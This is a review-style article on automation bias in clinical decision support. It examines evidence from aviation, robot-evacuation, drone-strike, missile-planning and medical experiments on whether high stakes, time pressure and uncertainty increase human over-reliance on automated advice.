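# Automation bias in clinical decision support when stakes, time pressure and uncertainty are high

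## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice, or to take its lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase in the 1990s after studying pilots in a simulated flight, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues recount in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009). Linda Skitka's group then repeated the finding with students. The students knew that the automated aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were fully reliable, yet many followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Mosier's formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, describes people using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking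 and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that is often useful.

In medicine, the automated system is usually clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment suggestions about a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) cites a 2014 federal report that also counted documentation templates and reference information as CDS.

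Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is a commission error, which is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of software that interprets electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the software's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners that the patient did not need.

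An omission error occurs when a user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software raised no alert. The same participants also acted on clinically wrong alerts, so one program can produce both kinds of error.

Besides failing to look for contrary evidence, people may see it and give it too little weight. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a mix-up between Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the order-entry system. A nurse later noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet did not match the handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display.

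Reliance is how often, or how far, a person's decision follows the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when the person could have known better, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite results of badly calibrated trust. Some researchers use "reliance" more narrowly. In a scheme that Alberdi and colleagues describe, "compliance" means acting on a warning and "reliance" means doing nothing because no warning came. Undue compliance then leads to commission errors, and undue reliance to omission errors.

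### The claim about stakes, urgency and uncertainty

A common view is that over-reliance grows with the criticality, urgency and uncertainty of a decision. Criticality, or the stakes, is how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Urgency, which experimenters usually call time pressure, is how little time there is to decide. Uncertainty is how unclear the case is to the person deciding, because the evidence is ambiguous, unfamiliar or missing. Emergencies tend to combine all three, but a decision can have one without another. For example, a chemotherapy dose for next week is critical but not urgent, and a rash can be hard to diagnose even when it is harmless.

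Several sources link automation bias to time pressure, and some also link it to uncertainty. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, repeats a finding that the bias is especially strong in ambiguous cases and under time pressure. Stone, Jessup and colleagues (2022), in *Design Thinking Framework for Integration of Transparency Measures in Time-Critical Decision Support*, expect the bias most in complex, time-critical situations, under heavy workload, or when the operator receives confusing information. The FDA holds that the risk rises when clinicians have too little time to consider other information, according to *A Relaxing 2026*, Mondaq's legal summary of the agency's guidance.

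The proposed reason that criticality would increase automation bias is that doctors fear taking the blame alone if they override the software and harm a patient. PSQH reports a related suggestion, that people hand over responsibility to an automated system along with the task. But the same fear could just as well make a doctor check more carefully, and studies of accountability give this some support. Two experiments found that making people answerable for their decisions increased their vigilance. In a third, outside pressure made no difference, although people who felt accountable of their own accord made fewer errors.

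Checking advice takes time and accepting it takes almost none, so time pressure is likely to reduce checking first. But it also leaves less time to read and absorb the advice, and a hurried clinician might fall back on habit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it.

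Time pressure can also cause omission errors in people who are not deferring to the machine. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A more sensitive program usually marks more harmless areas too, and the reader has to spend time ruling each one out. That leaves less time to search the rest of the image, so the reader may miss a cancer even without trusting the software. Uncertainty can have a similarly indirect effect. A reader who would otherwise recall a woman with a borderline feature as a precaution may instead wait to see whether the software marks it. Their study found bias effects among readers who said they mistrusted the tool.

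Uncertainty is usually thought to increase automation bias by lowering doctors' confidence in their own judgement. John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied operators of automated systems, described reliance as a trade-off between self-confidence and trust in the machine. One study of physicians found that they accepted a program's advice more readily when they felt less sure of their own diagnosis. This explanation is better supported than those for high stakes and time pressure, but the evidence shows only that reliance increases. Deferring to the software in unclear cases is sensible if it is usually better than an unsure doctor. It becomes over-reliance only when the advice is wrong and the doctor could have found that out.

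### Ways of measuring it

Doctors also make mistakes without computers, so a wrong decision after wrong advice does not prove that the advice caused it. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers can show a case with wrong advice to some clinicians and the same case without advice to a comparable control group. Dividing the first group's error rate by the second's gives a risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the wrong advice made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the risk of error. This method estimates the average effect of the advice but does not identify which clinicians were swayed by it.

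A before-and-after design does identify them. The clinician first answers alone, then sees the advice and answers again. A negative consultation is a case in which a correct first judgement changes to a wrong one after the person sees wrong advice. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) calls negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias, because they leave out people who would have been wrong anyway. Four studies with similar designs put the rate between 6% and 11% of cases:

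| Study | Negative consultations | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1999 | 6% | 12% of cases gained a correct diagnosis |
| Westbrook, 2005 | 7% | Correct answers rose from 29% to 50% |
| Berner, 2003 | 8% (21 of 272) | |
| McKibbon, 2006 | 11% | |

These percentages look small partly because of their denominators. In the Westbrook study, only 29% of answers were right at the start, so only those could become negative consultations, in which a right answer changes to a wrong one. If the 7% is a share of all answers, the clinicians lost about a quarter of their initially right answers. The studies also reported negative consultations only incidentally and had no control for them, and some people change a right answer on a second look regardless of what the computer shows. In the McKibbon study, physicians consulted electronic information resources of their own choosing, which is quite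 different from using a program that offers a diagnosis unprompted.

Other researchers report the net change in accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, so that gains from the first don't hide losses from the second. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found a gain of 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and a loss of 4.8 points when it was incorrect. Among students, the loss was 9.6 points.

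Negative consultations suit answers that are plainly right or wrong. For an estimate on a scale, such as a patient's risk of cancer, researchers use the weight of advice. If I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, the software shows 60%, and the doctor settles on 30%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the software's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. A negative weight means the doctor moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the doctor moved past it. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

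According to Rosbach and colleagues, people on average move about 30% of the way towards advice, while in one study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment general practitioners moved about 54%. Whether 54% is too much depends on the quality of the advice. It is generally reasonable to give well-meant, independent advice the same weight as one's own view, which means moving 50% of the way, and by that standard most people under-use advice. A high weight is therefore evidence of reliance, but to find over-reliance researchers have to measure the weight people give to wrong advice.

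Researchers also use an alternative formula that keeps every value between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice: |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|). This formula does not show whether the person moved toward or away from the advice, because both give a positive score.

Asking clinicians how much they trust the software is easier than measuring how they act on its advice, but it is a poor substitute. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 experiment mainly with nurses, participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice overall. The two groups differed in training and task, so neither study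 shows how often clinicians in general rely on AI advice.

### The two older reviews

For their review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened more than 13,000 papers and included 74 studies, most of them from healthcare and aviation. In most of the studies, decision support improved performance overall. Kate Goddard's thesis explains how the team arrived at the review's best-known figure, which concerns the effect of incorrect support.

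Goddard combined four healthcare studies that were similar enough to pool. In three of them, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, some with an erroneous computer reading and some without. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug-infusion orders for children, which were either computer-generated or handwritten. With the erroneous computer output, 231 of 427 decisions (54%) were wrong, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the control groups. The weighted risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

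Goddard's analysis of four studies found that erroneous advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, or about 12 percentage points. Goddard described the analysis as small and indicative, and two of the studies were individually compatible with no effect. Rosbach and colleagues credit the figure to a later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, but the calculation is Goddard's. The analysis compares wrong computer output with no output, so it does not show whether the effect is larger when a case is critical, urgent or unclear.

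The review by Goddard and colleagues offers much weaker evidence about what contributes to automation bias than later citations suggest. It named workload, task complexity and time constraint, on the theory that all three use up mental capacity and push people towards the computer's answer. In the thesis, Goddard presents the effects of complex tasks and heavy workloads as a hypothesis, and bases the point about time pressure on a suggestion in a single study from 2001. Goddard also cites an experiment in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. The thesis's discussion of causes does not cover the size of the stakes. Yet Stone and colleagues cite the review for the view that automation bias is most likely in time-critical situations, and Romeo and Conti write that it identified time pressure as making the bias more likely.

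Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias can occur even when people have only one task. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had mostly believed that it occurred only when people had several tasks to juggle. Lyell and Coiera selected 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, in which participants could have done the task by hand and could have checked the automation. The single tasks that showed the bias typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had high verification complexity, meaning that the computer's answer was hard to check.

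This result is relevant to both urgency and uncertainty, because either can make checking harder. It also suggests that a deadline may not matter much when the advice can be checked at a glance. But the evidence was weak, because few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Lyell and Coiera concluded only that the bias "appears to be associated" with mental load.

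Both reviews predate today's AI systems. Romeo and Conti's later review covers 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. It adds the user's knowledge of AI and the complexity of the system's explanations to the list of influences. The International AI Safety Report (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Fluent, confident prose from a language model might increase the bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

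### Why more reliance need not mean worse decisions

Suppose that a doctor using clinical decision support sees 1,000 cases, and that the advice is right in 900 and wrong in 100. With plenty of time, the doctor rejects 50 of the right suggestions and 60 of the wrong ones. In a hurry, the doctor rejects 10 of the right suggestions and 20 of the wrong ones. Assume that rejecting right advice is always an error and rejecting wrong advice is always a correct decision.

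| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (correct) | 850 | 890 |
| Rejects wrong advice (correct) | 60 | 20 |
| Rejects right advice (error) | 50 | 10 |
| Follows wrong advice (error) | 40 | 80 |
| Total correct | 910 | 910 |

Time pressure has raised reliance on the software from 890 cases to 970 without changing the number of correct decisions. Errors from following wrong advice have doubled, from 40 to 80, but needless rejections of correct advice have fallen by 40. A study that measured only accuracy would therefore show no harm from time pressure, and one that measured only agreement with the software would show a large effect. The change may still matter to patients. If the wrong suggestions include a fatal dose and the right ones are mostly routine reminders, the hurried doctor does more damage with the same accuracy.

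Whether hurry raises or lowers a doctor's overall accuracy depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a doctor rejects about 5.6% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice when unhurried, but about 1.1% and 20% when hurried. If these rates stay the same and 20 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, the doctor gets about 973 cases right when hurried and 938 when unhurried. If 500 are wrong, the figures are about 594 and 772. Experimenters often include far more wrong advice than a working system would give, because they need enough errors to count. Overall accuracy may therefore fall more in such an experiment than it would in a clinic, where it might even rise.

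A study can show that stakes, urgency or uncertainty increases over-reliance only if it varies that factor, keeps the rest of the task the same, and includes wrong advice. An experiment in which every participant works under time pressure can detect automation bias but not the effect of time pressure on it. If the advice is always right, an experiment can show that people follow it more when hurried, but doing so may be appropriate rather than a sign of over-reliance.

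## Reliance when the stakes are high

The idea that danger increases automation bias came largely from flight simulator experiments, but the best-known of these did not vary the danger. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who monitored a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. The participants were 80 undergraduates earning course credit, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, which describes the experiment more fully.

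The students steered an aircraft with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

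Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. On balance, though, the aid helped, and students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

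The students in the experiment risked nothing, whereas a pilot who misses a warning can crash. No group flew a version in which mistakes mattered less, so the experiment cannot show whether danger increased or reduced automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the results as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits.

Professional pilots make similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft, some of whom later remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Accountability makes a mistake more serious for the person who makes it, so this result gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes alone would change how carefully pilots check.

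A 2001 experiment tested pilots' reliance on advice about icing, which is dangerous partly because the crew can see little of its effect on the aircraft. The flight recorder of an airliner that crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, had logged 96 kinds of data, many of them relevant to the accident, but the crew had no access to them in flight (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002). In the experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do.

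Accurate information from either the status display or the command display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Wrong information harmed performance most when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. One possible reason commands did more harm is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out a response, and may notice in doing so that something doesn't fit. The experiment provides evidence about the form of advice and about uncertainty, but little about stakes, because icing was a serious hazard on every approach.

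### Experiments that vary the risk

Skitka's NASA report also describes three experiments that did vary the risk. In each, students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. Skitka told them how reliable each source was and asked which they would follow.

In the first study, 70 students imagined flying an airliner after hearing a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Shutting down the wrong engine would be more dangerous if the nearest airport was far away, so Skitka varied the distance to the airport. The distance made no difference. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable.

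The other two scenarios offered a choice between acting and doing nothing. In one, 69 students imagined driving home at night when either the computer or the gauges indicated engine trouble and the other did not. They tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. One source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed, which would cut off electricity to thousands of people, and the other showed no problem. Students favoured the shutdown, especially when an overheating reactor could release radiation.

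Higher stakes thus made people more likely to take the safer action, and more likely to follow the computer only when it recommended that action. If doctors behave the same way, then when a patient could die, they will be more willing to act on a software alert, which could cause commission errors. They will also be more willing to act on a worrying blood pressure reading that the software has ignored, which would prevent omission errors.

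Skitka regards the preference for action as a bias, because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But this can be sensible. Suppose that a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show none. If the two make mistakes independently and overheating was as likely as not to begin with, the chance that the reactor is overheating is

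(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Most people would shut down a reactor that had a 31% chance of leaking radiation, even though the gauges are the better instrument. If the initial chance of overheating was only 1 in 100, the chance of a leak drops to about 0.4%, and a shutdown makes sense only if a leak would be more than about 220 times as bad as a needless blackout. Similarly, whether a doctor who acts on a doubtful alert is relying on it too much depends on how likely the alert is to be right and how much worse it would be to miss a real problem than to act needlessly.

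These experiments showed the students the contrary evidence, so they cannot establish whether higher stakes make people more likely to look for it. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to check, since students who could see both sources did not favour the computer. If so, the written scenarios left out the step where most errors arise.

One experiment suggests that risk can shift people toward automation. In 2012, Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes asked 40 people to choose routes for a military convoy using a human adviser and an automated map. When the risk of attack was higher, participants followed the adviser less, which suggests that they relied more on the map. However, a person could prefer the map to the adviser and still check it carefully.

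### Following a machine in an emergency

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment that used a simulated emergency rather than a written scenario. Forty-two volunteers, most of them college students, first followed a guide robot to a conference room without knowing the purpose of the study. For some of them, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said that it had broken down. Researchers then filled a corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

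According to the institute, every volunteer followed the robot. But Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed it, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. The counts probably differ because all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, while the others took part in exploratory tests of different kinds of failure. When the robot made obvious errors during the emergency, people began to question it, but some still followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

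It is hard to say how much of this was trust. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, warn that people can appear to trust a robot when they see no alternative. They treat the risk of trusting as the loss a person would suffer if the trust were misplaced, multiplied by the chance that it is. The person weighs this against their tolerance for risk.

On this account, higher stakes should make people less willing to trust a machine, provided they have a safe alternative. Someone in a burning building may not have one. If either exit could be blocked, choosing the wrong one is equally bad whether or not the robot suggested it, so the sensible choice is the exit more likely to be open, however high the stakes. A volunteer who assumed that an emergency robot had information about the fire had a reason to follow it, although half of the volunteers in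 the main experiment had just watched it perform badly.

The study had no comparison group that left the same building without an emergency. The institute reports that in earlier computer simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. That contrast suggests that emergencies increase deference, but the smoke-filled corridor differed from the simulations in many ways besides the stakes. One was time pressure, which the researchers thought might have made the robot seem like an authority.

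Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice on simulated drone strikes. To make the task feel serious, they showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation caused by a strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

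When the robot disagreed, 135 students in a laboratory changed their answers 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. In these trials, accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot's introduction had included a warning that it could make mistakes.

Participants relied heavily on a useless robot adviser, but they had little chance of discovering that it was useless. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they could have inferred that it was faulty from its frequent disagreement. However, a partner as accurate as the laboratory participants, making independent mistakes, would have disagreed with them in about 40% of trials, or roughly five out of 12, and the robot disagreed in six. Participants never learned which answers were right, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

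The experiment also lacked a low-stakes version, such as the same memory task with pictures of shops and houses, in which people might have changed their answers just as often. Uncertainty had the clearest influence. Laboratory participants who changed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

Participants were less willing to follow the robot when that meant changing their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" and firing than when it meant the reverse, even though the instructions had said that sparing enemies would also cost innocent lives. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. A doctor might similarly demand more evidence before accepting advice to operate than advice to wait, even if both could be fatal.

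People may also defer less on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants with a robot adviser often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following the robot blindly. But these were the participants' own explanations, and the experiment with nurses showed that stated distrust is a poor guide to behaviour.

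### Avoiding algorithms in grave decisions

Other research finds that people are less willing to use an algorithm when the consequences are serious. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students to imagine running a business and assign a service to either an algorithm or a human expert. They told the students that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Students earned €4 for a success, whatever the service.

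Each student considered one of six services. Three could have grave consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. The researchers expected students to think harder about the grave decisions and therefore choose the better-performing algorithm more often. Instead, 51% chose it for the grave services and 71% for the trivial ones. For MRI scans, 13 of 24 students chose the algorithm.

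Because the algorithm was the better option, avoiding it was under-reliance. The difference of 20 percentage points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 36 points by a standard calculation. The services also differ in more than their gravity. For instance, weather forecasting already depends heavily on computers, and some students may not have believed that an algorithm could drive better than a person. An experiment that varied the gravity within a single task, as Filiz and colleagues suggest, would be far more informative about medicine. It could, for example, compare scans for life-threatening and less serious conditions.

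Earlier findings conflict. Filiz and colleagues cite an experiment by Castelo and others in which distrust of algorithms varied with the type of decision. They also cite one by Renier and others that varied the harm caused by an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, and found no effect. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, a 2025 paper, states that studies have consistently found greater scepticism about AI in high-stakes settings such as healthcare. Renier's result suggests the evidence is less consistent than the paper claims.

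### Choosing a tool and receiving its advice

The volunteers in the smoke followed a robot that had failed, while many of Filiz's students rejected an algorithm they knew was better. This may be because the students decided in advance whether to use an algorithm at all, whereas the volunteers already had the robot's directions in front of them. Rejecting advice that has already arrived is harder than turning down a tool beforehand, because it requires having a better answer ready.

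A second experiment by the Georgia Tech group gives this explanation some support. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people recruited online had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice. Before each round, they chose whether to use a robot guide. The researchers created pressure with either a cash bonus for a fast exit or a simulated risk of dying. Some robots went straight to the exit, some took a roundabout route, and some stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

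After a robot performed badly, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53%. People's answers about trust correlated strongly with their choices about whether to use the robot (0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match). But in the smoke-filled corridor, people who had seen the robot fail followed it anyway.

| Experiment | Stakes | When people decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, airliner scenario | Airport near or far | After seeing the computer's advice and the gauges | No effect of risk |
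| Georgia Tech Research Institute, corridor | Apparent fire | As the robot pointed to an exit | 37 of 42 followed the robot |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Simulated killing | After the robot's answer | 58% and 67% switched when it disagreed |
| Robinette and colleagues, maze | Cash bonus or simulated survival | Before each round | Trust fell by 53% after poor performance |
| Filiz and colleagues | Grave or trivial service | Before the service began | 51% chose the algorithm for grave services, 71% for trivial ones |

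The pattern in the table fits the explanation fairly well, but other differences between the studies could also produce it. Filiz's students could turn to a human expert, while the people in the corridor and the drone simulation had only their own judgement. The students also knew the algorithm's exact success rate. In the maze, people avoided the robot because they had seen it fail, which is a different reason from fear of the consequences. Skitka's students could see the computer's advice but showed no general tendency to follow it, probably because they could see the contrary evidence just as easily.

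Timing also seems to affect whether a machine can regain trust. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the Georgia Tech researchers had a robot apologise for a mistake or promise to do better. These messages restored trust when the robot gave them as it asked people to trust it again, but not when it gave them straight after the mistake. People's willingness to follow a machine may therefore depend more on what they hear when they are deciding than on what they concluded earlier.

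A proper test would vary the timing and the stakes together. Researchers could give doctors the same scan with the same wrong advice, and describe the suspected disease as either deadly or mild. Half the doctors would choose beforehand whether to consult the software, and the other half would see its advice automatically. If the explanation is right, fewer doctors would choose to consult the software when the stakes are higher, but those who see the advice automatically would be no less likely to follow it.

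In hospitals, the person who chooses a program is often not the person who receives its advice. A hospital may buy software after long deliberation, and a doctor may then see its recommendations whether or not they would have chosen it. General wariness about medical AI therefore protects only weakly against over-reliance at the bedside.

When doctors can choose whether to consult a program, their caution about consulting it can conceal greater reliance on its advice among those who do. Suppose that 70 out of 100 doctors consult a program in a minor case and 35 of them accept its wrong advice. In a grave case, only 50 consult it, but 30 accept the advice. The number of doctors misled by the program has fallen from 35 to 30, but the rate among those who consulted it has risen from 50% to 60%. The rate could rise simply because the more sceptical doctors stopped using the program. Researchers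 who examined only its users would conclude that high stakes had increased automation bias.

Over-reliance can also do more damage in grave cases without becoming more common. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses addressing the bias where its consequences are most severe. That recommendation does not depend on high stakes making doctors more prone to the bias. If doctors follow wrong advice in 20% of minor cases and 10% of grave ones, but each mistake in a grave case does ten times as much harm, the expected harm from a piece of wrong advice is still five times as great in grave cases.

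## Reliance against a deadline in laboratory tasks

Time pressure is easier to create safely in a laboratory than danger is. Several groups have varied the time available while keeping the rest of the task much the same, with conflicting results. In some experiments, people relied more on the computer when they were hurried, and in others the deadline made no clear difference. In one, people followed the computer's advice less when they had less time to consider it.

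### Finding targets and planning missile strikes

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. Some had less time than others, and some had a less reliable aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

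As in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the effect of greater reliance depends on how often the advice is wrong. A simple model also takes account of how accurate the person is without it. Suppose a person follows the aid in a share r of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the aid is right with probability p and the person with probability h, then

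accuracy = r × p + (1 − r) × h

Suppose a deadline raises the share of cases in which people follow the aid (r) from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers their accuracy in the remaining cases (h) from 0.85 to 0.70. If the aid is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 89% to 92.5%. If the aid is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 61%.

In Rice and Keller's original experiment, people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people complied with it and did at least as well as the aid alone. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might eliminate under-reliance. This would be risky in a hospital, since hurried doctors would probably accept more wrong advice too.

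In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) varied how hard the targets were to find and found that time pressure helped less when they were easy. Under the model, this is probably because people can find easy targets by themselves, so h is already close to p and they gain little by deferring.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues measured how often people asked a computer for help with missile planning. Sixteen people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles to missions. They could work by hand or call up a computer-generated plan, which always obeyed the basic rules but was usually not the best available. They had five minutes in the relaxed version. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after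 three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan.

The odds of calling the automation more often were twice as high in the hurried version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans did not differ significantly, and neither did the sequences of mouse actions that the researchers used to identify people's strategies. But the new orders not only shortened the time but also made people plan twice, which gave them a second occasion to call the automation, so some of the increase may not have been due to time pressure.

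Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had decided early that an unfamiliar tool was not worth learning. The participant who made the best plan under time pressure trusted the algorithm, ran it after the new orders arrived, and then improved its plan by hand. A deadline can therefore stop people from using help they have to seek out, even when it would save them time.

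### Accepting wrong advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured over-reliance with a game in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and logical rules for choosing a medicine, so players needed no medical knowledge. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that matched the player's final answer.

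In the main experiment, 316 people played for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Some saw the AI's advice at the start, and others gave their own answer first. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point towards the accuracy score.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
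| No AI | | | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Advice second | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that a deadline can increase over-reliance. The rise among people who answered first was smaller and only marginal. But accuracy fell by only three points in both groups, compared with 15 points for people without AI. The AI alone would have scored 70%, far better than a hurried person working alone, so deferring to it did little harm to accuracy on average.

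Some of the over-reliance may also have been a sensible compromise. Players could quickly confirm that an inferior medicine was acceptable, and a hurried player might have knowingly settled for it. A doctor who prescribes an adequate antibiotic because there is no time to find the ideal one makes a similar choice, which is different from accepting the wrong drug.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had worked under time pressure kept working in much the same way after the timer was removed.

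*Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had been hurried in the first session continued to comply with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. Complying was useful because the aid was so accurate. However, an experiment that tests the same people with and without a deadline may underestimate the deadline's effect, because habits formed under time pressure carry over.

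### Luggage screening and the order of advice

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people examined X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid, and some with an aid of low reliability. Everyone had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds to inspect others. The aid gave its verdict before people inspected the image in the first experiment, and after the inspection but before their final decision in the second.

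When the advice came first, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. This counts against any large increase in reliance, at least on the highly reliable aid, because its accuracy should have protected hurried people who deferred to it. When the advice came second, time pressure harmed only the people working alone. Those with either aid did no worse at 4.5 seconds than at 9.

Time pressure improved performance in the drone task but not in either of these experiments. People with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

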